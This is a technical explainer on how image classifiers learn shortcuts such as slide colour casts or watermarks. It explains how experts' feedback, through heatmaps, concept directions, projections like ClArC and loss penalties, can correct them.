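# Correcting learned shortcuts with expert feedback: concept suppression, feature constraints and loss penalties

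## Learned shortcuts and the three ways an expert can correct them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks. A training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the right answers (labels) attached to the training examples. This procedure does not specify which properties of the input the network should use. If an irrelevant property happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, the network can score well by relying on it.

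A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it, so a model that relies on it fails when the cue no longer predicts the label. The feature in the data that the shortcut exploits is called a confounder. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers instead of the lungs. Many researchers call this reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

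The training data alone do not show that a cue is invalid, but an expert can often tell. A pathologist, for example, knows that the tint of a slide is not a sign of cancer. There are three main ways to build that knowledge into a network: suppressing the misleading concept inside the trained model, restricting the features the model may use, and penalising reliance on the cue through the training loss (the quantity that training minimises).

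### Why training favours an easy cue

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of tissue, some healthy and some containing breast cancer metastases. The images come from several hospitals, and their colouring differs between hospitals. Delzer and Bender took images from two hospitals, one with a pink cast and one with a more purple cast, and picked 1,000 of them so that the cast matched the diagnosis 98% of the time. They created this link themselves, but it could easily arise by accident if slides were pooled from one hospital that mostly screens healthy people and another that specialises in treating breast cancer.

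With two diagnoses and two colour casts, every slide belongs to one of four groups. A group is all the examples that share both a class and a confounder value, and an example's group label is the record of which group it belongs to. The 800 slides in the training set divide like this:

| | Colour cast of the first hospital | Colour cast of the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue | 49% (392 slides) | 1% (8 slides) |
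| Metastases | 1% (8 slides) | 49% (392 slides) |

The two groups of eight are minority groups, rare because their diagnosis and colour cast seldom occur together.

Standard training minimises the average loss over all 800 slides. If L₁ to L₄ are the average losses in the four cells of the table, reading left to right and top to bottom, this average is 0.49 L₁ + 0.01 L₂ + 0.01 L₃ + 0.49 L₄. A network that uses only colour gets 784 of the 800 slides right, or 98%. A network that ignored colour, used the tissue instead, and got 95% right in every group would be far more useful in a new hospital, but it would make more errors on the training set.

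Colour is also much easier to learn than the shape and arrangement of cells. When several cues predict the label, neural networks tend to rely on the simple ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. The 16 exceptions do little to counteract it, because they carry 2% of the weight in the average and a large network can memorise them. This apparently happened with the network that Delzer and Bender trained, which classified every training slide correctly in all four groups and then failed on new slides from the minority groups. Once the training error is close to zero, further training does little to make the network use the tissue itself.

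### Why ordinary testing misses the fault

Developers normally hold back part of their data as a validation set and judge the model on it. This guards against memorising but not against shortcuts, because the held-back examples come from the same source and contain the same link between confounder and label.

Two other measures reveal the fault. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the accuracies on each group, so a group of eight counts as much as a group of 392. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

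The gap between these and ordinary accuracy is clearest in Squares, an artificial dataset in the same study. Each image shows a small red square on a plain background, and the class depends on whether the square is dark or bright. The confounder is the brightness of the background. In what Delzer and Bender call the symmetric version, it matches the class in the proportions given in the table above. They trained a standard image network on 800 of these images without correction, and it scored 97.5% on the 200 validation images. On a test set of 1,600 images, with 400 in each group, it scored 51.1%, which is about chance, and 1.8% on the worst group (seven of 400 images).

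The validation set holds 98, 2, 2 and 98 images in the four groups, so an accuracy of 97.5% means five errors. The average group accuracy on the same images was 49.7%, which is only possible if the network got all four minority images and one other wrong. Those four errors were evidence of the fault, but overall accuracy, the usual summary figure, obscured them. Delzer and Bender also followed the common practice of keeping the version of the network that scored best on validation, so the selection step favoured the shortcut.

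The Camelyon17 network's accuracy drops in the same way, from 99.0% on validation to 55.3% on a balanced test and 9.2% on the worst group. Its average group accuracy on the validation set was 75.0%, well above the 55.3% on the balanced test, because one of the two minority groups had only two slides and the network classified both correctly. Accuracy on a group of two can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so group measures are imprecise when groups are this small.

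Some confounders do less damage. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the confounder was the person's sex, the uncorrected network reached 38.2% on its worst group, despite the same 98% link. Delzer and Bender attribute this to complexity: sex is harder to detect from a face than brightness is from a background, so the network is less likely to use it as a shortcut.

### Scanners that a disease model can recognise

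A cue can be invisible to people. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light, which allows doctors to map properties such as blood oxygen. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied images of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease. (This is Christoph Bender, not the Sidney Bender of the reproducibility study.) The images came from two scanners of the same commercial model.

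The team first tried to remove the scanners' traces from the images by repairing the signals of faulty sensors, filtering noise and aligning the depth of the skin. A network could still identify which scanner had produced an image. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other, was 1.0, and still 0.98 on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres when the network was given all the wavelengths. Disease was much harder to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

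Bender and colleagues then trained disease classifiers on sets of 96 people, half of them ill and half scanned on each machine, while varying how strongly illness was linked to the scanner used. With a moderately strong link, the classifier did well on test data that preserved the link and got steadily worse as the link weakened or reversed. Bias was already evident when 30 of the 48 patients had been scanned on one machine and 18 on the other, an imbalance that could go unnoticed in a study pooling several clinics. When the link was perfect, the predictions depended only on the scanner. Because the link was created by resampling, the experiment demonstrates a possible failure rather than one observed in clinical use. The two scanners were also different versions of the same scanner model, which may account for part of the effect.

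Classifiers trained on balanced data showed no notable difference between the scanners. Balancing is the obvious remedy when there is enough data, but the Camelyon17 example has too little: a balanced set could hold only eight slides per group, or 32 in total. This shortage is a major reason to ask an expert.

### Where each correction acts

A neural network processes its input in layers and can be split in two at any layer. The earlier layers form the feature extractor g, which turns an input x into a list of internal numbers. The later layers form the head h, which turns those numbers into a decision. The model's output for x is h(g(x)).

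A network can carry information about a confounder without using it. In the classifiers that Bender and colleagues trained on balanced data, the early layers still held plenty of information about the scanner, but the decisions did not appreciably depend on it. So an expert's correction to a pathology network only has to stop the colour cast from influencing the decision, and some information about the cast can remain in the network.

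Concept suppression corrects the shortcut by adding a step at the cut between the extractor and the head. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, here the colour cast. A concept direction is a vector in the space of internal numbers along which that property varies. The added step removes each slide's component along this direction, or sets it to the same fixed value for every slide. If the direction is accurate, pink and purple slides no longer differ by their colour in the numbers the head receives.

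A feature constraint limits which features the extractor may compute or pass on. For the tissue slides, an expert might approve features that describe cells and exclude those that respond to staining, so that the head uses only the approved features. Suppression removes a single concept the expert has rejected, whereas a constraint can block every feature the expert has not approved.

A loss penalty changes the weights during training by adding a term to the usual loss that measures how strongly the output reacts to the cue. Minimising the combined loss shifts the weights until this reaction is small. Developers can measure the reaction at the input, so that the penalty affects both the extractor and the head, or at the cut between them, so that it affects how the head uses the extractor's output. The penalty is no longer applied after training, and the model's structure is unchanged.

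Researchers disagree about how strictly to enforce a correction. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, argued for a penalty over a hard constraint because human annotations can be imprecise, and a penalty lets the model use a marked feature if the data support it strongly enough. That freedom is a drawback when the expert is right and the data strongly support the shortcut. Penalties have been more popular in practice. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, tabulated 22 entries for methods that take feedback through explanations. Ten add a term to the loss, one imposes a hard constraint, and several of the others change the training data instead.

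### Correcting the model or overruling a prediction

All three corrections last because they change how the model processes every later slide. When a pathologist overrules a wrong prediction, she changes the result for one patient but leaves the model as it was, so it will make the same error on the next slide with the same misleading tint. A standing rule that rewrites certain outputs is more consistent, but the underlying network still relies on the tint.

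A more basic weakness of overruling is that it only happens when someone notices a wrong answer. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, drew attention to predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. In the Camelyon17 example, if purple is the tint that goes with cancer, a model that calls slides cancerous because they are purple will be right on nearly every purple slide. When the model is right, the expert has nothing to overrule, and confirming the label adds more evidence for the shortcut. The expert needs to see the model's reason and be able to object to it separately from the answer.

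### Where the idea came from

An early system of this kind was EluciDebug, an email sorter that displayed the words behind each decision and let users change their weights directly. That works for a simple word-counting model but not for a network with millions of weights. For neural networks, Ross and colleagues had an expert mark the parts of an input that should not matter, then penalised the model's sensitivity to them during training. They tested this on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner, whose shade depended on the digit in training but was random in the test. The uncorrected network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. Marking the patches raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

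Teso and Kersting made correction a repeated exchange, which they named explanatory interactive learning. In each round the model presents a prediction with an explanation, and the user can correct either one. When the user objects to an explanation, their method adds copies of the input to the training data, with the irrelevant part scrambled and the label unchanged. In a similar patch test on images of clothing, adding one such copy per training image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%.

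Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the approach to detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves. Their network scored a suspiciously high 99%, and its explanations showed that it recognised infected samples by the nutrient gel under the leaf. A plant biologist ruled that the background was never a valid reason, and the team retrained the network with a penalty for using it. The team simulated the expert's feedback by using this one ruling to mark every image. Accuracy on images with the original background fell to 95%. When the team replaced the background of the test images with the average values of the full training images, the corrected network scored 82% and the uncorrected one 50%. On ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, which contain far less information than the team's many-wavelength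 images, no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely.

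## Finding the shortcut and recording the expert's judgment

The plant biologist in the sugar beet study had an easy case because the gel is a separate part of the picture and one judgment applied to every image. More often, a developer has to search hundreds or thousands of predictions for a suspected shortcut, show it to an expert, and record the expert's judgment in a form that a training algorithm can use. The form matters because a mask drawn over pixels allows different corrections than a label or a sentence does.

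### Heatmaps

An attribution method scores how much each pixel contributed to a decision, and a heatmap draws those scores over the image. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the network's output score and works backwards. Each neuron in the layer below receives a share of the score proportional to its contribution, then divides that share among the neurons that fed it, and so on down to the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

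Delzer and Bender applied LRP to a network that detects smiles in celebrity portraits. They had added a watermark to every photograph and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. The heatmaps showed high relevance at the watermark. For one unsmiling person with a bold watermark, the mouth was evidence for "not smiling" and the watermark was evidence against it.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image the network relied on, but not which property it used there. The location is enough to identify a watermark, but the colour cast of a tissue slide covers the same pixels as the cells, so a high score over a cluster of nuclei could reflect their shape or their stain. Each heatmap also explains only one image, and the heatmaps for images without the confounder may look sensible. An expert might have to check many of them before concluding that a network is sound.

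### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, reduces this work by sorting the heatmaps into groups. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced the method, which runs as follows:

1. The developer computes a heatmap for every image of one class. Mixing classes could produce clusters that merely separate the classes.
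2. A similarity score compares each pair of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ. A usual choice is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical heatmaps and falls towards 0 as they differ. The setting σ controls how fast it falls.
3. These scores define a graph in which each heatmap is a point. Links join each point to its nearest neighbours, with the similarity as the strength of the link, and all other links are zero.
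4. If S is the matrix of link strengths and D is the diagonal matrix of each point's total, the developer computes L = I − D⁻¹S and takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. They give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, and strongly linked heatmaps end up close together.
5. A clustering algorithm groups the points, or a person outlines the groups by hand on a two-dimensional plot. The expert then looks at images from each group and decides whether they have an invalid cue in common.

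Each group should correspond to one of the network's strategies. If one group holds all the purple slides, the expert has found the colour cast and has also labelled every slide by whether it has the cast.

Clustering heatmaps of the input works best when the confounder always appears in the same place. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* on a network that detects melanoma. They had added a black circular rim to some images to imitate the view through a microscope, and these images formed a group. Images containing a ruler, which can lie anywhere, stayed scattered. When the team instead clustered relevance scores from a layer inside the network, ignoring position, the images with rims and the images with rulers each formed a group.

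An unusual group may not be a shortcut, because a valid strategy that the network seldom uses will also stand out. Pahde and colleagues found that a dominant shortcut may not look like an outlier, so looking for unusual groups can also miss real shortcuts.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harsher conditions, with only ten images in each minority group. They also built asymmetric versions of their datasets, in which the confounder is evenly split in one class and appears in only 2% of the other. Of nine dataset versions, five gave usable labels. The failures were both versions of the blond-hair task, the asymmetric version of the smile task and the symmetric version of Camelyon17. (One sentence of the study names the symmetric smile task as the failure, but its tables give labels and results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.)

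Usable labels were not always accurate. They were nearly perfect on Squares, with its simple background cue. On the symmetric smile task, however, SpRAy put 30 images into a minority group that really had ten members, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

SpRAy sometimes grouped images by something other than the planned shortcut. In Camelyon17, a few slides from one hospital had a black bar across part of the image. All of them happened to show healthy tissue, and SpRAy grouped slides by the bar instead of the tint. In the blond-hair task, the groups often followed the background colour. These may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this.

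They also got almost nothing usable from automatic clustering, even after trying many settings, and had to outline groups by hand. They knew which confounder they were looking for, and they question whether someone without that knowledge could have reproduced the result. An expert auditing a new model usually lacks that knowledge.

### Concepts, patches and edited images

A developer can also sort the network's internal features instead of the images. For each neuron, the developer collects the images or patches that activate it most and shows them to the expert on a sheet. Neurons that the network uses in similar ways can share a sheet. In the melanoma network, Pahde and colleagues found one unusual group of neurons that responded to rulers and another that responded to a bluish tint, a kind of cue that a heatmap cannot isolate. An older technique, automatic concept extraction, cuts the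 images into regions and groups similar ones, so the expert reviews patches without reference to single neurons.

Someone has to interpret every sheet, though they don't have to name the shortcut in advance. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and the list may not include a feature that matches the confounder. On chest X-rays that the team had artificially brightened, clustering the images clearly showed the brightness, but the plot of internal features did not.

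Counterfactual images make the cue visible by changing it. An algorithm edits an image as little as possible until the model changes its answer, and the expert compares the two versions. In the smile task, one edit gave an unsmiling person a smile, which is a valid reason to change the answer. Another made the watermark bolder but did not change the mouth. For the tissue slides, a revealing edit would turn a pink slide purple without changing the cells.

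Such images are hard to make because the smallest change that flips a neural network's answer is often faint noise that means nothing to a person. Delzer and Bender used the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, an algorithm that keeps its edits realistic by making them through an image generator trained on the same data. It follows a smoothed copy of the classifier, which makes meaningless edits less likely. It also changes one feature at a time and blocks features it has already changed, so several edits of one image can expose several shortcuts.

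### What the expert gives back

Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates*, separate feedback about the whole domain from feedback about single observations. A radiologist might describe the region that matters in every X-ray, or draw a box around the fracture in each one. In both cases, a developer has to translate the feedback into a change to the data, the loss or the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues found that researchers had paid too little attention to this translation when the expert is a doctor or lawyer rather than an engineer.

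| What the expert provides | Effort | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| A pixel mask on each image | An outline per image, possible only if the cue has a location | A loss penalty at the input |
| A yes-or-no label for the confounder on each image | A glance per image | A concept direction, for suppression or a penalty; rebalancing the groups |
| Ticks against a list of concepts | One decision per concept, however many images there are | A feature constraint; suppression of a rejected concept |
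| A verdict on each counterfactual | One ordinary classification per edited image | Retraining with edited images added |
| A sentence describing each class | A few minutes of writing | A loss penalty, once another model has turned the text into masks |

Masks work for watermarks and bandages but not for a colour cast, which has no outline. Yes-or-no labels work for both kinds of confounder, but they require at least one class to have examples with and without the confounder, so that the two can be compared.

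Verdicts on counterfactuals avoid this requirement. The expert only decides whether the edited slide still shows healthy tissue, which is a pathologist's normal work and needs no understanding of heatmaps or groups. The algorithm can also create combinations of class and confounder that are missing from the data. However, the expert must judge many images. Delzer and Bender made four edits for each of 1,000 images, which required 4,000 verdicts per dataset. They used a second network, trained on balanced data, instead of a person to give the verdicts, so their results do not show how well a tired pathologist would do.

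Pahde and colleagues reduce the labelling work by using a rough concept direction to select images for the expert to review. A few labelled images give a first direction v. For every other image, with internal numbers a, the score v·a estimates how strongly the concept is present. The expert reviews the highest-scoring images first and corrects their labels, and the developer then recomputes the direction. For rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays, the highest-scoring images that weren't labelled as containing the object did contain it, and the original annotators had missed it.

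The developer can also use this direction to make masks, by tracing the score v·a back to the pixels, as LRP does with the network's output, and keeping the pixels whose relevance is above a threshold. These masks fitted the microscope rim poorly because the networks responded mainly to its inner edge, while the true mask covered the whole dark area.

### A vision-language model in the expert's place

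Describing each class takes the expert the least work, but a loss penalty needs masks. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, CVPR 2026) converts the descriptions into masks with a large vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The method, LVLM-VA, starts by picking the training images on which the small classifier is most confident, because an easy shortcut tends to produce confident answers. On a set of knee X-rays, 56% of the images picked this way contained the confounder, compared with 25% of a random sample.

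For each image, the method computes a heatmap and divides the areas that supported the classifier's decision into clusters, seven in the medical tests. The vision-language model receives the image, the clusters, the correct class and the expert's description of that class. It then writes an assessment of whether each cluster covers something relevant. A second call to a language model turns that text into a yes or no for each cluster. The rejected clusters form the mask, and the developer retrains the classifier with the penalty that Koebler and colleagues took from Ross and colleagues.

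The confounder in the knee X-rays was a letter tag that appeared on half of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. With GPT-4o as the vision-language model, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points over seven training runs, while overall accuracy was maintained. Discarding images until the groups were equal in size raised worst-group accuracy further but lowered overall accuracy considerably. On photographs of skin lesions, where the confounder was coloured bandages, LVLM-VA was the only one of the four methods tested that improved worst-group accuracy while maintaining overall accuracy.

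The choice of vision-language model mattered a great deal:

| Model | Rejected clusters that really contained part of the tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Newer models have replaced all three. The middle column counts only rejected clusters, so it does not show how many tags a model missed.

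Eighteen people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging agreed with the decision to reject a cluster in 88% of cases. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a bandage or a letter as irrelevant, but weaker evidence that it can replace a specialist, since most people could recognise these too. Koebler and colleagues concede that their model could not judge which part of a knee matters, and it succeeded because the tag was plainly not part of the knee.

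The ovarian follicles in Delzer and Bender's study would be a harder test. The number of cell layers shows whether a follicle is mature. Size does not, although it usually goes with maturity, and no cluster of pixels separates cell layers from size. Koebler and colleagues also point out that some experts recognise a pattern by intuition and would struggle to write the description.

### Whether the order of examples biases the feedback

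When people give the feedback, they see the model's explanations one after another, usually in an order the algorithm chooses. That order may affect how they judge the model. In an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who first saw a system succeed later relied on it too much, while people who first saw it fail underrated it. But those participants could not correct the system, which is the purpose of the feedback here.

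*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025, presented at AAAI-26) reports two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face, though no classifier existed. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images, and the model's box was right on 60% of them. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed level for the third. On average, participants' own boxes covered 76%, 76% and 75% of the face. Order had its clearest effect on difficult images where the model's box was wrong. On these, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the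 model's by 19%, against 24% in each of the other groups, so they followed the model slightly less. The groups' ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ.

The second experiment compared two sessions. In the first, the supposed classifier was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images, depending on the group. Participants then heard that the model had been updated, and everyone judged the same 40 images. Coverage of the face was 78% in all three groups, and agreement with the model did not differ significantly between them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

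Image difficulty affected coverage far more than order did. In the first experiment, coverage fell from 88% on easy images to 62% on difficult ones, and from 80% to 69% when the model's box was wrong. The blur and the time limit explain some of this, but a penalty based on such boxes would still reproduce their errors. The task also required no expertise. A pathologist deciding whether a faint tint is a legitimate sign of disease is more open to being swayed by the model's record, and these experiments do not test that.

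### From labels to a concept direction

Suppression requires a direction in the network's internal numbers, which the developer finds using the yes-or-no labels. The developer runs the labelled slides through the feature extractor to get a list of numbers a for each slide. Each slide's label q is 1 for purple and 0 for pink.

The original method trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe computes w·a + b and answers "purple" when the result is positive. Its weights w serve as the concept direction. The pattern method, which *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proposed as a replacement, uses the covariance of the internal numbers with the label, divided by the label's variance:

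v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

For a yes-or-no label, this is the difference between two averages. If a fraction p of the slides is purple, and the purple and pink slides have means μ₁ and μ₀, the covariance is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives v = μ₁ − μ₀.

The two methods can disagree even on tiny examples. Suppose the extractor produces only two numbers, and the labelled set holds four healthy slides:

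| Slide | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Pink, thin | 1 | 1 |
| Pink, thick | 3 | 3 |
| Purple, thin | 3 | 1 |
| Purple, thick | 5 | 3 |

Purple tint adds 2 to the first number and nothing to the second. Thickness adds 2 to both. The pink slides average (2, 2) and the purple ones (4, 2), so the pattern method returns (2, 0), the effect of the tint.

The probe, by contrast, has to separate the colours. The first number alone is not enough, because a thick pink slide and a thin purple slide both have a 3. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the thickness and leaves 0 for both pink slides and 2 for both purple ones. A probe that separates the colours by the widest margin therefore has weights along (1, −1). It detects purple perfectly, but its weights are 45 degrees away from the direction in which the purple tint changes the numbers.

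*Navigating Neural Space* identified this general fault in probe weights, and it affects correction. Removing each slide's component along (1, −1) would leave the pink slides at (1, 1) and (3, 3) and the purple ones at (2, 2) and (4, 4), so some of the tint would remain. Removing the component along (2, 0) instead would make pink and purple slides of the same thickness identical.

The four slides were all healthy so that cancer would not affect the difference of the means. Suppose instead that the developer averages over all 800 training slides from the Camelyon17 example, where purple is the tint that goes with cancer, and that cancer adds 4 to the second number. Only 2% of the pink slides show cancer, so their second number averages 2.08. For the purple slides, 98% of which show cancer, it averages 5.92. The difference of the means is now (2, 3.84), which points more towards cancer than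 towards purple. Suppressing this direction would remove much of the evidence the network is supposed to use.

Comparing pink and purple slides within one class removes this error, because all the slides have the same diagnosis. However, the average for purple healthy slides then comes from only eight examples.

### Accurate probes that follow the wrong feature

Using images from only one class keeps the diagnosis out of the direction, but not other features that accompany the concept. If the purple slides also tend to be thicker, thickness will enter the direction under either method. The usual check is the probe's accuracy on new images, but Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that this accuracy does little to guarantee that the direction represents only the concept.

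They trained probes for 148 everyday objects, such as horses and cars, on the activations of a standard image network. Each probe learned from 50 images with the object and 50 without. For horses, they then collected 50 images without a horse that the probe had wrongly flagged as having one, and trained a second probe using those as the positive examples. Because none of its training images contained a horse, the second probe could learn only what tends to surround or resemble horses.

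Across all the objects, these deliberately wrong probes identified the real object with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the normal probes. The directions of the wrong and normal probes were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles). The similarity between the directions for "sink" and "toilet" was lower, at 0.44. Much of what a normal probe learns is therefore probably context.

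Another test replaced the background of each test image with a random one. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary probes and from 80% to 54% for the pattern method, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the drop may come from the pasted images looking unnatural, but the pattern method gave no protection in this test. It cancels variation unrelated to the label, like the thickness in the four-slide example, and keeps anything that varies with the label. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the method is accurate with few examples but improves little with more, because an average gives a rare counterexample little weight.

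Probes trained to match pixel masks of the object held up best when the backgrounds were swapped, falling from 63% to 59%. Making a probe ignore position raised the 59% to 61%. So outlines, which take an expert the most effort, can also produce a better direction, though only for concepts that have an outline. For a colour cast, the developer has to rely on varied examples and on tests in which the tint changes and the tissue stays the same.

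## Suppressing a concept inside a trained model

Once a developer has a concept direction, they can suppress the concept by adding one step to the network, sometimes without retraining. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2019) proposed two methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The projective version (P-ClArC) removes the confounder from every example. The augmentative version (A-ClArC) adds the confounder to examples while the developer retrains the head, so that the confounder no longer distinguishes one class from another.

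### The projection formula

P-ClArC places its step at the cut between the extractor and the head. Let a be the numbers that the extractor produces for one slide. Let v be the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and let z be the mean of the clean examples, meaning those without the confounder. The step replaces a with

a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Multiplying a vector by vvᵀ gives its part along v, and multiplying it by the identity matrix I leaves it unchanged. The first term is therefore a without its part along v, and the second term adds the part of z along v. The equivalent form a′ = a − (v·a − v·z)v is easier to work by hand. Here v·a − v·z is how far the slide lies from the clean mean along v, and the subtraction moves it back by that distance.

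Suppose the extractor produces only two numbers, the first for tumour evidence and the second for hospital colour. The clean slides average z = (1, 1), and a strongly tinted slide has a = (2, 5). If the direction is exactly the colour axis, v = (0, 1), then v·a = 5 and v·z = 1, so the step subtracts 4v from a and gives (2, 1). The colour value now matches the clean average, and the tumour evidence is still 2.

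If the direction is tilted towards the tumour evidence, with v = (0.6, 0.8), it is 37 degrees from the colour axis, a smaller error than the probe's 45 degrees in the four-slide example. Here v·a = 5.2 and v·z = 1.4, so the step subtracts 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.28, 3.04). This leaves (−0.28, 1.96), so the tumour evidence is gone but some of the tint remains.

The tilted direction also harms a clean slide that needed no correction:

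| Slide | Before | After projection along (0, 1) | After projection along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted | (2, 5) | (2, 1) | (−0.28, 1.96) |
| Clean | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1.64, 0.52) |

Both slides started with the same value for tumour evidence. After the tilted projection, their values differ by 1.92 solely because of their colour. The head would still use this value as a measure of tumour, although it now partly measures colour.

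P-ClArC therefore assumes that every other concept is orthogonal to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. They also tested random directions on handwritten digits with a colour confounder. Projecting along these directions left the network far less accurate than applying no correction.

### Choosing the layer

Two concepts that overlap at one layer may be separate at another, so the choice of layer matters. Anders and colleagues compared several layers in VGG-16, a standard image network, trained on everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Confounders that always occupy the same pixels were easiest to remove early. For instance, many of the laptop pictures showed the same computer-drawn lid from the same angle. Projecting after layer 4 reduced the network's reliance on the outline of the lid, while projecting after layer 10 also reduced its reliance on parts of the picture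 printed on the lid.

Confounders that change position and shape were easier to remove in later layers. For example, many pictures in the class "stole" (a kind of shawl) showed shop mannequins. The direction for "mannequin head" also covered the stole at layer 4, but covered almost only the head at layer 10.

The pictures of stoles with rounded corners all showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the direction for "rounded corners" included the stole. Projection at layer 4 removed the corners, but at layer 10 it mostly removed the stole.

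Suppressing a colour cast probably works best early in the network. On the coloured digits, the direction captured the tint more precisely at the input than after the first layer. However, Delzer and Bender warn that finding the best layer may take an extensive search. The Camelyon17 validation set has so few minority examples that a developer could hardly tell which of the candidate layers works best.

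### When the head needs retraining

P-ClArC was designed for a confounder that occurs in only one class, such as a watermark on some truck pictures. In that case, the network has already learned to tell clean trucks from clean examples of other classes. Projection makes every image resemble a clean one, so the existing head can still classify it.

In the Camelyon17 example, the tint occurs in both classes and nearly determines the label. Suppose the head adds the tumour evidence to twice the colour and predicts "cancer" when the total exceeds 8. The tinted slide (2, 5) scores 12. After a perfect projection to (2, 1), it scores 4 and the head predicts "healthy". Since every slide now has a colour of 1, the head would predict "cancer" only when the tumour evidence exceeds 6. The projection leaves the tumour evidence intact but makes the threshold wrong, and fine-tuning the head can correct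 the threshold.

The developer should freeze the layers before the projection and update only the layers after it. The direction v describes how the extractor encoded colour when the developer measured it. If the extractor keeps training, it may encode colour along another direction, which the projection would not remove. Training would favour that change because colour still predicts nearly all the labels.

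Freezing the extractor also prevents the network from learning new features. Anders and colleagues valued P-ClArC without retraining mainly as a way to estimate more fairly how well a network performs without the confounder. They did not expect it to make the network generalise better.

### Adding the confounder instead

A-ClArC uses the same formula, but z is the mean of the examples that have the confounder. If those slides have an average colour of 5, the clean slide (2, 1) becomes (2, 5). Every slide now has the tint, so the tint no longer separates the classes. But the head still uses the tint as evidence of cancer, so it would classify most slides as cancerous until the developer retrains it.

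Adding a confounder can be easier than removing one. An opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it, so no formula can recover them, but pasting the watermark onto a clean image is easy. The difference is much smaller for a tint. Delzer and Bender had to choose arbitrarily which hospital's colour to treat as the confounder, and the opposite choice would have swapped adding and removing.

In their tests on internal numbers, Anders and colleagues added the confounder to each example with a probability of 50%, and blended the original and altered numbers equally. When a slide's tint comes and goes at random, relying on it causes errors, so training reduces its weight. If all training slides had the same tint, its contribution would be constant and training would not lead the head to give it less weight, so the added step would have to stay in the network after training.

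Their clearest result came from the digits, where they worked directly on the pixels. They coloured a fifth of the training images of one digit. The networks scored about 99% on similar test images, but some fell to 10%, no better than guessing, when every test image had that colour. They then continued training the networks with a fifth of the images of every digit coloured. Afterwards, all the networks did almost as well on fully coloured test sets as on ordinary ones.

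For photographs, Anders and colleagues used concept directions and retrained the networks for ten passes through the data. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall, and the networks became much less sensitive to the directions. However, for pictures of ocarinas (small wind instruments) with a coloured pattern, the network still relied on part of the pattern. Anders and colleagues suspect that the direction did not represent the pattern well.

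### What else a projection removes

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which coloured plasters appear only beside harmless moles. They added the direction for "plaster" to the network's layer 10 activations for every training image. The average probability the network gave the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the probability of a mole rose from 0.51 to 0.94. P-ClArC's projection brought them back to 0.96 and 0.52.

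The projection removes the same direction that the researchers had just added, so this test can succeed even if the direction has little to do with plasters. At the input layer, adding the direction lowered the probability of a mole, so the direction did not represent the shortcut. Projecting it out still raised the probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83.

The heatmaps are better evidence. After projection at layer 10, the network relied less on the plasters and more on the moles, but after projection at layer 4, it often relied less on the moles too.

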